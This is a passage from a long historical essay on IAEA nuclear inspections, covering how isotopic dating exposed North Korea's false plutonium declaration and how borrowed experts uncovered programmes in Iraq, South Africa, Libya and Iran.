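The inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste from its separation. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. An IAEA official told Albright that the North Koreans were willing to provide waste but had no proper way to extract it. The North Koreans had to improvise, and some of them received excessive doses of radiation.

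### How isotopes date a separation

Wiping surfaces for particles in this way is called environmental sampling. An article in the IAEA's bulletin describes how an inspector rubs a surface with a cotton cloth 10 centimetres square. Plutonium and uranium dust is so fine and persistent that some almost always stays behind. Fedchenko describes the procedure as it stood in 2007. Each set of samples contained six cloths, and the agency analysed two and kept four in reserve. It replaced the site's name with a code number so that laboratory staff would not know which country the samples came from.

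The laboratory ionises the atoms and sorts them by mass, which shows how much of each isotope is present. The agency's own laboratory could detect 70 femtograms of plutonium-239, or 70 millionths of a billionth of a gram. When a sample holds only a few useful particles, technicians can lay its particles on a sheet of plastic and put it in a reactor. Neutrons split some of the atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic that show which particles to pick out for analysis. The agency later used particle analysis to expose undeclared enrichment work in Iran.

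The mixture of isotopes in plutonium indicates how long and how intensely the operator irradiated the fuel. Plutonium-239 forms first. An atom of it that stays in the reactor may absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, and then another to become plutonium-241, so more irradiation produces a larger share of the heavier isotopes. Reprocessing doesn't change these shares, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Plutonium from one batch of rods therefore has the same mixture in the finished product, in the waste and on the walls of the glove boxes.

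A different isotope gives the date of separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and half of it is gone after 14.35 years. Purification removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium starts with almost none, and the americium then builds up at a known rate. Leaving aside the slow decay of the americium itself, the ratio after t years is:

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.35) − 1

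This gives about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. A laboratory can calculate the date from the measured ratio. If a swipe has picked up dust from different years, the result is a misleading average, so taking samples from many spots helps. The decay products of three other plutonium isotopes can also be used for dating.

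The agency sent the North Korean samples to its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and to affiliated laboratories in the United States and Europe. The plutonium in the glove boxes should have been just over two years old, but the americium indicated that plutonium had been separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Plutonium in the waste and in the glove boxes also had a different share of plutonium-240 from the declared plutonium, which implied that the North Koreans had processed other fuel rods too. The agency calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had stated. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be some undeclared plutonium to go with the waste and some undeclared waste to go with the plutonium.

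North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It provided few operating records to support these claims. Some American and IAEA officials told Albright that the explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for those in the glove boxes.

The agency could not work out from the samples how much plutonium was missing, because a trace on a cloth shows the plutonium's age and composition but not the size of the batch it came from. The North Koreans might have gained a few tens of grams if they had reprocessed extra fuel from the research reactor, or several kilograms if they had taken more rods from the larger reactor.

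Analysts relied on intelligence about a 1989 shutdown of the reactor for that larger estimate. The American defense secretary said publicly that the shutdown had lasted 100 days, while another official later said it was closer to 70. Albright estimates the shutdown was long enough to replace at least half the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. If that fuel had been irradiated as much as the samples indicated, it would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium.

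### The hidden waste and the refused inspection

A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, so the agency looked for the waste left from separating it. Blix put this at about 200 cubic metres per kilogram, so ten kilograms would leave about 2,000 cubic metres of radioactive waste that needs proper storage.

In September 1992, two agency officials visited a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. They saw one storey with some military equipment and nothing nuclear, and they had no instruments for finding a hidden basement. That autumn the United States gave the agency satellite photographs taken over several years. Early photographs showed a two-storey building and trenches running to it from the laboratory, as if for pipes. Earth covered the lower storey in later ones.

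Other pictures showed an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, the usual layout of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. The agency knew of a similar site near Baghdad. The North Koreans had since covered theirs with earth, removed the road and planted trees. An American official told Albright that the North Koreans had camouflaged both places not long before inspections began.

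The agency first asked informally for access to both sites, then requested a special inspection on February 9, 1993. The safeguards agreement allows such a request when a state's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job, and the inspection can extend to places the state has not declared. The agency had never before requested one for an undeclared site. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's objections that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts and that, given those doubts, it couldn't ignore the photographs.

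Blix showed the photographs to the agency's board in a closed session, and the board backed his request without a vote. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which in May only invited it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, but still refused to open the two sites.

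In December 1993, Blix reported to the board that no routine inspections had taken place since September and that safeguards on the declared plants had deteriorated, according to a 1994 IAEA document.

Inspectors could also look for the missing history in the fuel still in the reactor. It would have absorbed eight years of neutrons if it had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, but only five if the operators had replaced it in 1989. When North Korea shut down the reactor in April 1994 to unload it, the agency asked to select a few hundred rods from known positions, because rods near the centre receive several times as much irradiation as those at the edge.

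North Korea started unloading the reactor's fuel rods in May without the safeguards the agency had requested. It had told the agency that the job would take two months, but it worked day and night, used a second machine that Western intelligence hadn't known about, and nearly finished in less than one month. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond. The inspectors refused because nobody would then know where in the reactor each rod had been. They watched part of the unloading, but by June 2 they had lost continuity of knowledge about the rods' positions, and no later measurement could restore it.

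The agency's board cut off technical aid, and North Korea left the agency. The United States sought sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and brought back an offer to freeze the programme. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stop producing plutonium and eventually dismantle its plants in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. Alvarez (2020), who worked on securing the spent fuel, recalls that about 8,000 rods had to go into safe storage under IAEA surveillance.

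The framework postponed inspection of the two waste sites for at least five years. Fischer concludes that the United States had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as North Korea made no more. But in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty with immediate effect, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. Inspectors had exposed a false declaration within months, but they never established how much plutonium was missing.

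### What the North Koreans failed to foresee

The North Koreans had expected inspectors to look for waste, since they buried it. They seem not to have realised that dust in a glove box would reveal when they had worked there, or that earlier photographs of the waste sites would make the camouflage look suspicious. The agency and its helpers knew more than the state about what laboratories could measure, although the inspected state usually knows more than its inspectors.

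Physics helped the inspectors because North Korea could falsify its records but could not change the half-life of plutonium-241 or separate one isotope from another by chemistry. The inspectors also had to think of wiping the insides of the glove boxes, and they needed sensitive instruments, some of which were in American laboratories, and permission to enter the building. Blix attributed the findings partly to better techniques and partly to the information that the agency was now receiving.

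The episode counts against the 1946 fear that operators who know their process better than the inspectors can always falsify the accounts. The agency had no bomb programme and had not built the plant, but it still caught the lie, with help from a country that had been separating plutonium since the 1940s. This is good evidence that an inspector can have less experience building such plants and weapons than the operator if a more experienced party lends its laboratories and satellites, but weaker evidence about an inspector working alone.

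North Korea also quickly regained the advantage of surprise. In 1992 it let inspectors take the samples that revealed the discrepancy. By 1994 it was unloading the reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence they needed, whether or not it intended to. An inspection method that works because the other side hasn't thought of it may work only once.

A state that understood isotopic dating from the start could have made a more convincing false declaration. The samples showed evidence of several separations but not how much plutonium each had produced. North Korea might therefore have declared three small reprocessing campaigns, reported the fuel's irradiation truthfully and handed over waste that matched. The americium measurements would then have supported its declaration. The agency could still have checked the photographs, the volume of the waste and the fuel in the reactor, but it would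 have had much less reason to ask for them.

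## Iraq, South Africa and Libya: who supplied the weapons expertise

In North Korea, the inspectors had to find out how much plutonium the state had made, which was close to the IAEA's ordinary work. In Iraq, South Africa and Libya, they also had to investigate the design and manufacture of bombs, and the agency employed almost nobody who understood either. It borrowed outside experts, including Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in all three investigations. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) describes who the inspectors were, what governments told them in advance and what they were able to conclude. Because he stresses the value of lent experts and was one himself, the recollections of the agency's own staff are a useful check on his account.

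### Four places at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, but designed its weapons programme to get around them. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, wrote the original plan in the early 1970s. The plan was to buy complete nuclear plants abroad, let the IAEA inspect them, and then either defeat the safeguards or build secret copies of the plants (Albright and Hamza 1998, *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*).

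France sold Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, in 1976. Iraqi teams calculated that it could make 5 to 7 kg of plutonium a year, nearly a significant quantity, if the operators put in undeclared uranium and removed it before each inspection. They also planned to defeat the inspectors' cameras. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, so the scheme was never tested.

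After the Israeli bombing, Iraq set out to enrich uranium in secret. Every part of the programme began at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Rich Hooper, a statistician who later inspected Iraq for the agency, describes these visits in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews with former inspectors recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory. The site had hundreds of buildings, but the inspectors could enter only four places: two reactors, a store for fresh fuel and a small fuel workshop. After the bombing, Iraq had also surrounded the site with an earth bank more than 30 metres high, which hid most of it from view.

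Iraq cheated even in one of the four places. Garry Dillon, who later headed the agency's Iraq team, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) that Iraq irradiated undeclared uranium in the Soviet-supplied reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium. Inspectors looking for a loss of 8 kg had little chance of noticing that. Dillon puts the inspection effort in Iraq at no more than ten person-days a year from 1980 to 1990, or $1 million for the decade at about $10,000 a day. He compares this with estimates of Iraq's spending on its programme in the same period, which run as high as $5 billion.

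The agency could have done better even without bomb designers. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), a French weapons expert who later ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the whole international community for a system that checked only what states declared. Baute believes that a fuller declaration, the many published reports of the late 1980s and information from other governments would have revealed Iraq's apparent intentions before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Some governments already knew a good deal. The United States knew that Iraq was extracting uranium at a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, and bombed the plant for that reason on the third night of the air war in January 1991. According to Kelley, the IAEA did not know about the extraction.

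### An enrichment method from the 1940s

Iraq's largest enrichment project used electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS. The operator turns a uranium compound into vapour, gives the uranium atoms an electric charge and accelerates them through a vacuum into a magnetic field, which bends their paths into circles. For ions of mass m and charge q, accelerated by a voltage V into a field of strength B, the radius of the circle is:

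r = √(2mV/q) / B

Only the mass in the formula differs between the two isotopes, so an ion of uranium-238 follows a circle about 0.6 percent wider than an ion of uranium-235 does. If the wider circle has a radius of 1 metre, the two kinds of ion land about 13 millimetres apart after half a turn, so the operator can catch them in separate pockets.

Electromagnetic separation separates the isotopes well, but a beam carries very little uranium. A one-ampere beam delivers about 213 grams of natural uranium a day, including 1.5 grams of uranium-235. Even without losses, it would take about 25 years to collect enough for 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium. A plant therefore needs many separators, with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

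The United States built an electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) plant at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, with machines called calutrons, and used it to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It soon gave up the method for weapons because gaseous diffusion was much cheaper. But Iraqi scientists decided in 1981 that EMIS suited their country best and that centrifuges were too difficult, according to Albright and Hamza. Iraq began building a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, in 1987 and then a copy at Al Sharqat. Each was supposed to produce 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

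Outsiders probably overlooked the project because they expected Iraq to use a modern method. Western intelligence services had followed its purchases for centrifuges for years, and European newspapers had reported on them. The project's magnets, vacuum chambers and power supplies were ordinary heavy engineering equipment, and few people would have expected a state to spend a fortune on a method that the Americans had dropped in the 1940s. The advisers of 1946 had worried about factories that used a principle unknown to the inspectors, but this project used one that was already described in published histories.

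The first inspectors to arrive after the war, in May 1991, put Tarmiya on their list partly because it used so much electricity. They took many photographs but came back believing that it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose. Demetrius Perricos, the Greek inspector who directed operations, told PNNL that a man who had worked at Oak Ridge since the wartime bomb project then examined the photographs in Vienna and recognised the typical layout of "what we did at Oak Ridge". He sorted them into two piles. One showed large halls with high ceilings, where he said Iraq had meant to enrich uranium to about 5 percent, and the other showed smaller halls, where it would have enriched it further.

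Other clues now made sense, including the huge magnets that inspectors had seen at Tuwaitha, which the Iraqis had explained as physics experiments. During the second inspection, a team chased a half-covered truck while Iraqi soldiers fired shots. The team's photographs showed a large round calutron magnet. When the third team arrived in July, Iraq handed over a new declaration in which it admitted to the EMIS programme and confirmed the two stages that the man from Oak Ridge had described.

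Kelley thinks the agency's team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants alone. The team could not have started without American satellite images and EMIS specialists. Perricos's story supports him. Trained inspectors had walked through Tarmiya without recognising it as an enrichment plant, but a man who knew such plants from the inside recognised it from photographs. This episode shows more clearly than any other that a build gap can matter.

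But the United States had employed people like him throughout the 1980s and had satellites, and it had not identified Tarmiya either. The veteran needed pictures taken inside the building, which only inspectors with a right of entry could take, and they got that right because Iraq had lost a war. The 1946 advisers had thought a complete bomb programme too large to hide, but Iraq's had stayed hidden from the IAEA for about ten years. By then Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule and could not have produced its first 15 kg before 1992.

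### The Action Team and its borrowed specialists

The Security Council's ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave the inspectors powers that no safeguards agreement contains. They could go anywhere at any time, question anyone and take documents. Iraq had no say in the inspectors' nationality, equipment or length of stay. The Council created a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA took on the nuclear part and set up an Action Team outside its normal structure, initially with three professionals. The Council expected the work to take weeks or months, but it lasted until 2003, with a four-year break.

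The team drew its inspectors from two sources. The agency's Department of Safeguards supplied people who could trace the fuel Iraq had declared before the war, and who soon also had to measure tonnes of undeclared uranium. A few member states lent people from their nuclear laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services. Nearly all the Americans came from intelligence units of the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, and were trained in both intelligence analysis and weapons technology. The United States had first offered its Nuclear Emergency Search Team, with its own aircraft and several hundred people on call. Accepting would have overwhelmed the operation, and an all-American team would not have been credible because the United States had led the war.

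The IAEA had no centrifuge specialists of its own. Almost all of the specialists who went to Iraq came from the US Department of Energy or from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the partners in the enrichment company Urenco. They had followed Iraq's purchases for several years and went looking for particular machines by serial number, so they already knew things about the programme that the Iraqis had every reason to think were secret.

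Before each mission, the inspectors spent several days in Bahrain, where intelligence officers from coalition countries briefed them. Some of the American and British inspectors learned exactly what to look for and where. The United States also flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with UN markings over sites that UNSCOM chose. UNSCOM had only two people to interpret the pictures, so American and Israeli analysts helped. Rolf Ekéus, who headed the commission, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's collection that more than 30 governments gave it intelligence, though fewer than five did so regularly.

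The inspectors did not always protect the intelligence they received. American analysts had drawn maps from secret satellite images and given the buildings their own numbers. Inspectors showed these maps to the Iraqis against instructions, and the Iraqis began to use the American numbers in their answers. When the inspectors later obtained papers with Iraq's own numbers, the Iraqis refused to explain which building was which, and much of the effort to match the two systems failed.

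Some questions required expertise from outside weapons design. After rumours of a secret nuclear site at the Badush dam near Mosul, an American dam engineer joined an inspection to judge the construction work. French military divers searched the Tigris for pipes that might cool a hidden reactor. Neither search found anything suspicious. Kelley adds that some of the best information on the extent of the Iraqi programme came from its safety department, which had to provide firefighting at every site.

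### Seized documents and a defector

In September 1991 the sixth inspection team raided two office buildings for documents. American intelligence supplied the addresses, and Americans led the raids and made up about nine-tenths of the team. Baute told PNNL that Iraqi officials were moving the most damaging papers between hiding places, and that a human source revealed two of those places in time for the inspectors to get there. At the first building, the Iraqis held the team for five hours, took the papers away and later returned a sanitised set. At the second, the inspectors refused to give up what they had found and spent 96 hours in the car park before Iraq let them leave with it.

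One of the searchers had spotted two progress reports in Arabic on the nuclear weapon programme, which Iraq had always denied existed, and the team smuggled them out. The reports guided the inspections for years. The agency now needed people who could understand them, so it recruited Baute. In late 1991, according to a United Nations document, inspectors questioned Iraqi officials about the reports. The officials answered vaguely, but the team found further evidence of weapons development at a site called Al Atheer.

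By early 1994 the inspectors had destroyed the weapon facilities at Al Atheer, more than a year before Iraq admitted what they were for. The inspectors had worked fast because they feared that the Security Council would end the inspections early, and Kelley regrets how much evidence they destroyed before studying it. When they later asked about a building they had blown up, the Iraqis answered that the inspectors must have known what it was.

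In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former supervisor of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq tried to pre-empt whatever he might reveal by giving inspectors large quantities of documents on centrifuges and weapon design and letting them meet all the relevant staff. Previously they had usually met only a spokesman. When UNSCOM officials interviewed Kamel in Jordan, he ordered their Arabic interpreter out of the room, saying that the man worked for him.

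Iraq now also gave details of a crash programme. In August 1990 its leaders had ordered their scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from the country's research reactor fuel and make a single bomb from it within six months. The IAEA was safeguarding that fuel. Its inspectors might well have noticed that fuel was missing, but perhaps too late for anyone to act. The scientists fell several months behind, and the bombing of January 1991 stopped them. After the war, the inspectors accounted for all the fuel and had it removed from Iraq.

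Kelley roughly estimates that inspectors spent 3,000 person-days in the field from 1991 to 1995. Dillon puts the total at more than 5,000 by October 1997, on some 500 site inspections. Even the lower figure is 30 times Dillon's figure for the whole previous decade.

The participants do not quite agree on how inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme. Baute writes that they had broadly done so before Kamel fled. He credits unannounced visits, swipe samples, the study of Iraq's purchases and a mix of experienced safeguards inspectors and outside experts. He told PNNL that outside information was vital but probably a limited share of the whole. Kelley gives far more weight to foreign intelligence. He thinks environmental sampling added little in Iraq, where contamination of samples at the IAEA led to false accusations.

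Both claims about intelligence can be right. An address is a very small share of what an inspectorate knows, but nobody could have raided the two buildings without their addresses. The intelligence services also had gaps in their knowledge, and did not know about the centrifuge factory at Al Furat until Iraq declared it by mistake.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspections stopped in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Two months earlier, Albright and Hamza had argued that Iraqi scientists had probably kept working on weapon design in secret during the inspections, and could build a bomb within 2 to 12 months if they obtained the material. Albright had worked with the Action Team, and Hamza had helped to found the Iraqi programme. Few outsiders were better qualified, but they had to infer Iraq's current activities from its past ones.

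In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade, according to *Case Study*, a US commission's later chapter on Iraq. Inspectors returned on November 27. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2003) says that Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration on December 7, which mostly recycled earlier ones and denied that it had any weapons of mass destruction. *Iraq Declaration 'Totally Fails' to Meet U.N. Requirements* (Rhem, 2002) reports that Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, said the declaration "totally fails" to meet the Security Council's terms and indicated that the United States would start giving the inspectors intelligence.

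By then the agency had a standing Iraq office with more than 20 professionals and databases of sites, equipment and people. It could also send inspectors to check claims in person. The United States believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were centrifuge rotors. Inspectors visited the trading company that had asked for bids and read its files. The tubes were cheap, and their specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket.

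Forensic specialists from France and the American laboratories then searched one trading house after another. The French copied every bit on the companies' hard drives and computed a digital fingerprint of each copy, which would change if anybody altered a single bit. They left a second copy with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal, so that Iraq could prove any tampering by the inspectors. None of the transactions was nuclear, and some ring magnets that had aroused suspicion turned out to be for loudspeakers.

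On March 7, 2003, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme in 247 inspections at 147 sites, but that the agency needed more time to be sure. The invasion began that month. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, a large American intelligence operation, searched the country and confirmed nearly all of the agency's findings.

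The Action Team concluded that the CIA had assigned nobody to Iraq after 1998 and that newcomers were repeating suspicions that inspectors had settled years earlier. Baute thinks it also helped that the IAEA answered to 137 member states, since national analysts may feel pressure to follow a single political line.

The episode is good evidence that a small inspectorate with access can be right when far larger intelligence services are wrong. But the task was easier than in 1991. Sanctions had limited what Iraq could import, and its officials cooperated eagerly because they hoped to prevent a war. The inspectors were also testing specific allegations that others had already made, such as the one about the tubes.

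### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa made its bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no promise to the IAEA. Inspectors had regularly visited three of its facilities and found no weapons work because none was done there. By 1991 the government had secretly dismantled seven explosive devices, by Kelley's count. It joined the treaty that year and declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium without saying what it had been for.

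President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in March 1993. Perricos told PNNL that the inspectors would otherwise have had to raise the issue themselves, because the country had more uranium than its research reactor could have needed for fuel. Anyone who knew how much fuel the reactor used could reach that conclusion without experience building weapons.

The inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium. The enrichment plant's operators had kept 15 years of records that their own rules required them to destroy. Hooper and his colleagues used these records to reconstruct the plant's production with hand calculators. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated samples of the paper and ink, and all reached the same result. Hooper had never doubted that the records were genuine, because after a while he could recognise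 the idiosyncrasies of the people who had kept them.

Forden (2022), a researcher at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, is less satisfied, and argues in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* that a full account of South Africa's nuclear material proved impossible. Too much uranium had stuck inside the enrichment equipment, and outsiders were unfamiliar with the aerodynamic process that the country used. The agency therefore settled for working out what the enrichment plant had produced. Inspectors who had run such a plant might have done better, though they would have faced the same problem of stuck uranium.

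Perricos and his team did not know what a bomb consisted of. "We hadn't seen a nuclear weapon", he recalls. South Africa had kept important parts from each bomb, including electronics. The parts were numbered, and the records listed which part belonged to which bomb. Much of the verification was therefore matching the numbers on the parts to those in the records, which is auditing work.

The team also needed someone to judge whether the story made sense as engineering. Kelley, the only vetted weapons engineer on the agency's payroll, did so in about 30 person-days in the field. An American expert had briefed the team beforehand on what the United States knew.

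Perricos remembers the staffing a little differently. South Africa agreed that he, as head of the team, could see the weapon records with one person from a nuclear-weapon state. But the records were in Afrikaans, so he spent about four days in a vault with a Norwegian colleague who could make out the language. Both men agree that only a few people saw the records, and that South Africa gave the inspectors all the access they asked for except on two agreed subjects, foreign suppliers and military delivery systems.

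In September 1993 the agency reported that its findings were "consistent with the declared scope" of the programme and that it had found no sign of remaining weapon components. Forden points out that this is far from certainty and that accepting a country as disarmed is largely a political decision. The United Nations lifted its sanctions the next month, but inspectors did not measure the last drum of uranium until 2011. Forden thinks the inspectors were right not to make everyone wait for that measurement.

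To stop the designs from spreading, the inspectors trucked the weapon records into the desert and burned them. The IAEA then lost many of its own files on the day-to-day work in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. Most of what the agency had learned about verifying the end of a weapons programme is therefore gone.

### Libya's drawings

Western intelligence services, rather than the IAEA, discovered Libya's programme. They had been watching Libya's dealings with the Khan network, a Pakistani ring that sold enrichment technology. In October 2003 Britain and others intercepted large shipments of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and in December Libya gave up the programme. Libya also revealed that it had a complete set of drawings and instructions for a bomb from Pakistan, which the intelligence services had not known about.

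By then the IAEA could field its own centrifuge experts because of what it had learned in Iraq. It still lacked people who could judge a bomb design, so member states agreed that two engineers with security clearances, Kelley from the United States and another from France, should do so. The agency kept few records of the work, so Kelley's account is hard to check.

The two engineers had one day with the drawings before the documents were moved to secure storage in the United States and Britain, because the IAEA had nowhere safe to keep them. Secrecy rules barred the engineers from confirming or denying that the drawings were accurate. They reported that the arrangement of the parts was consistent with an implosion weapon, which uses explosives to squeeze its core, and that the agency could not model whether it would work. An expert on loan may therefore know more than he is allowed to tell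 the inspectors.

The engineers also used the drawings to list the machine tools and explosives that Libya would need to make the parts, and then went to see whether it had them. In about 30 person-days, they and their hosts visited some 20 facilities, including missile factories and explosives plants. They concluded that Libya had been largely truthful when it said it had done no work on building a weapon.

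This finding depended heavily on Libyan goodwill. No government had briefed the engineers. They rode in Libyan government cars with government drivers and chose the sites jointly with the organisation that had run the programme. They noticed that every site on Libya's list was within about 100 km of Tripoli, but without outside information they could do little about it. At one site, which Kelley describes as a biological weapons plant, they could tell that the work was not nuclear but could not identify it. Libya stopped cooperating soon after the United States and Britain declared themselves satisfied and the sanctions ended.

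### The Additional Protocol

The Iraqi programme came to light through a war, the South African one through a confession and the Libyan one through foreign intelligence, and routine safeguards revealed none of them. The agency began its reforms soon after the Iraqi discoveries. In the autumn of 1991 Blix enlarged his standing group of safeguards advisers from 14 to 20 and asked them for recommendations. Their proposals led to Programme 93+2 at the end of 1993, with Hooper as its manager. It was supposed to take two years but ran over, and it resulted in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

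Much of the protocol seems to respond to what went wrong at Tuwaitha. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those where it declares no nuclear material. Inspectors already on the site can ask to enter another building at two hours' notice or less. Elsewhere, the notice is normally 24 hours. The state must also report on its uranium mines, on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and on exports of certain equipment. Baute believes that with such powers the inspectors could have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

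Tarmiya would have been harder for inspectors because it was not on a declared site. They would have needed a reason to go there and someone who could recognise what they saw. The protocol gives inspectors better access and more information but no knowledge of bomb design, and it falls well short of the powers the Security Council gave them in Iraq.

Safeguards also still focus on nuclear material. A company in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya out of ordinary metal, and the IAEA missed it because the factory had no uranium. Libya's missile factories had vacuum furnaces that could be adapted to melt uranium for a bomb, and the agency's safeguards department dropped them from its inspections for the same reason.

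### What the agency had to borrow

The IAEA's own accountants could handle declared material. They accounted for Iraq's reactor fuel and, with the help of good records, for South Africa's enriched uranium. To find hidden enrichment plants or assess a bomb, the agency relied on people from states that had built such things. The agency as an institution did not know how to build a bomb, but some people on its teams did, so it is misleading to say that inspectors caught these programmes without that knowledge.

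The agency narrowed that gap for centrifuges by learning about them between 1991 and 2004, but it cannot do the same for weapon design because its statute forbids it to spread that knowledge. Kelley proposes a standby group of cleared inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states, so that the agency would not have to improvise each time.

Borrowed experts bring their governments' interests with them. Some of UNSCOM's missile inspectors used their visits to plant listening devices unrelated to their mandate. This ruined the commission's reputation, and the United Nations replaced it in 1999. Governments can also withdraw their help. After 1998 they gave the agency almost no information on Iraq, and in 2002 much of what the United States supplied was ten years old.

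Expertise was also of little use without access to sites, documents and people willing to talk. The American specialists who explained Tarmiya in 1991 could not have done so a year earlier. Two engineers did in Libya what had taken thousands of person-days in Iraq, largely because the Libyans showed them around. Even the best experts would have much less to work with in a state that admitted nothing and had not lost a war.

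The countries that lent weapons experts were also far ahead of the inspected states in nuclear technology. Iraq was copying a type of plant that Americans had operated in 1945, and Kelley calls South Africa's bombs extremely elementary.

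## Iran: detection by traces, and inspection after access is lost

Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium. Inspectors established within months that this was false, even though Iran had altered the workshop where it ran the tests before letting them take samples. As of late 2026, the IAEA cannot say where Iran keeps a stock of highly enriched uranium large enough for about ten bombs, because Iran has stopped letting inspectors see it.

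### Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop

Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974, but routine inspections did not reveal its enrichment programme. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the country was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. Many observers suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information. The IAEA asked to see the site, and Iran acknowledged a centrifuge programme around the time of the director general's visit on February 20 and 21, 2003, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

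Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building one in secret did not in itself break its agreement. Testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium would have broken it. Iran said it had relied on simulations instead.

In June the IAEA sent centrifuge experts to judge whether the programme could have got so far without using any uranium. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the agency did not accept that this was possible. The judgement required knowledge of centrifuges, which the agency had begun to acquire in Iraq. But an expert's disbelief is weak evidence against a government's denial, so the inspectors also wanted samples.

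The inspectors were most interested in the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. They saw part of it in March, but Iran would not let them wipe surfaces for samples. The director general asked again in May, and his staff did so again in July (IAEA, 2003). When Iran agreed in August, the inspectors noticed that Iran had considerably modified the premises since March. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory.

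The IAEA reported in November that the swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and that the particles did not match any material Iran had declared. Samples from the pilot plant at Natanz contained other types of highly enriched particles.

Iranian officials replied that the traces had come with equipment bought abroad. An agency spokesman, quoted by PBS (2003), warned against "jumping to conclusions" and said that inspectors had to examine every scenario. Iran's explanation implied that some of the centrifuge parts were foreign, although Iran had earlier presented the centrifuges as its own work. In September the agency's board demanded a full list of the imported parts by the end of October. The explanation also did not account well for the low-enriched particles. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas between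 1998 and 2002. It had previously told inspectors that the missing gas had leaked from its cylinders.

The agency could not check Iran's story about imported parts without particles from the supplier for comparison. Pakistan, where the Khan network had obtained the equipment it sold to Iran and Libya, lent centrifuge components for sampling in 2005. The results largely supported Iran's account of the highly enriched particles. In early 2006 inspectors were still looking for the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones, according to an IAEA (2006) update.

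The dust showed that Iran had lied in its declaration, but it would have been wrong to take the highly enriched particles as proof that Iran had made bomb material. Iran knew far more about its programme than the inspectors did and had months to clean up, yet it failed to remove every particle, and a few were enough to contradict its declaration. To interpret the particles, the agency needed help from the country whose machines had left them.

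### Monitoring enrichment under the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use. The agreement also gave the IAEA more ways of checking than it had in any other country.

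One was a device on the pipes at Natanz that measured enrichment continuously. It counted gamma rays of an energy characteristic of uranium-235 and calculated the total amount of uranium in the pipe from the pressure and temperature of the gas:

enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe / all uranium in the pipe

Inspectors previously took samples and waited for laboratory results, which gave an operator time to raise the enrichment level and lower it again between visits. The new device let inspectors learn of a change almost at once.

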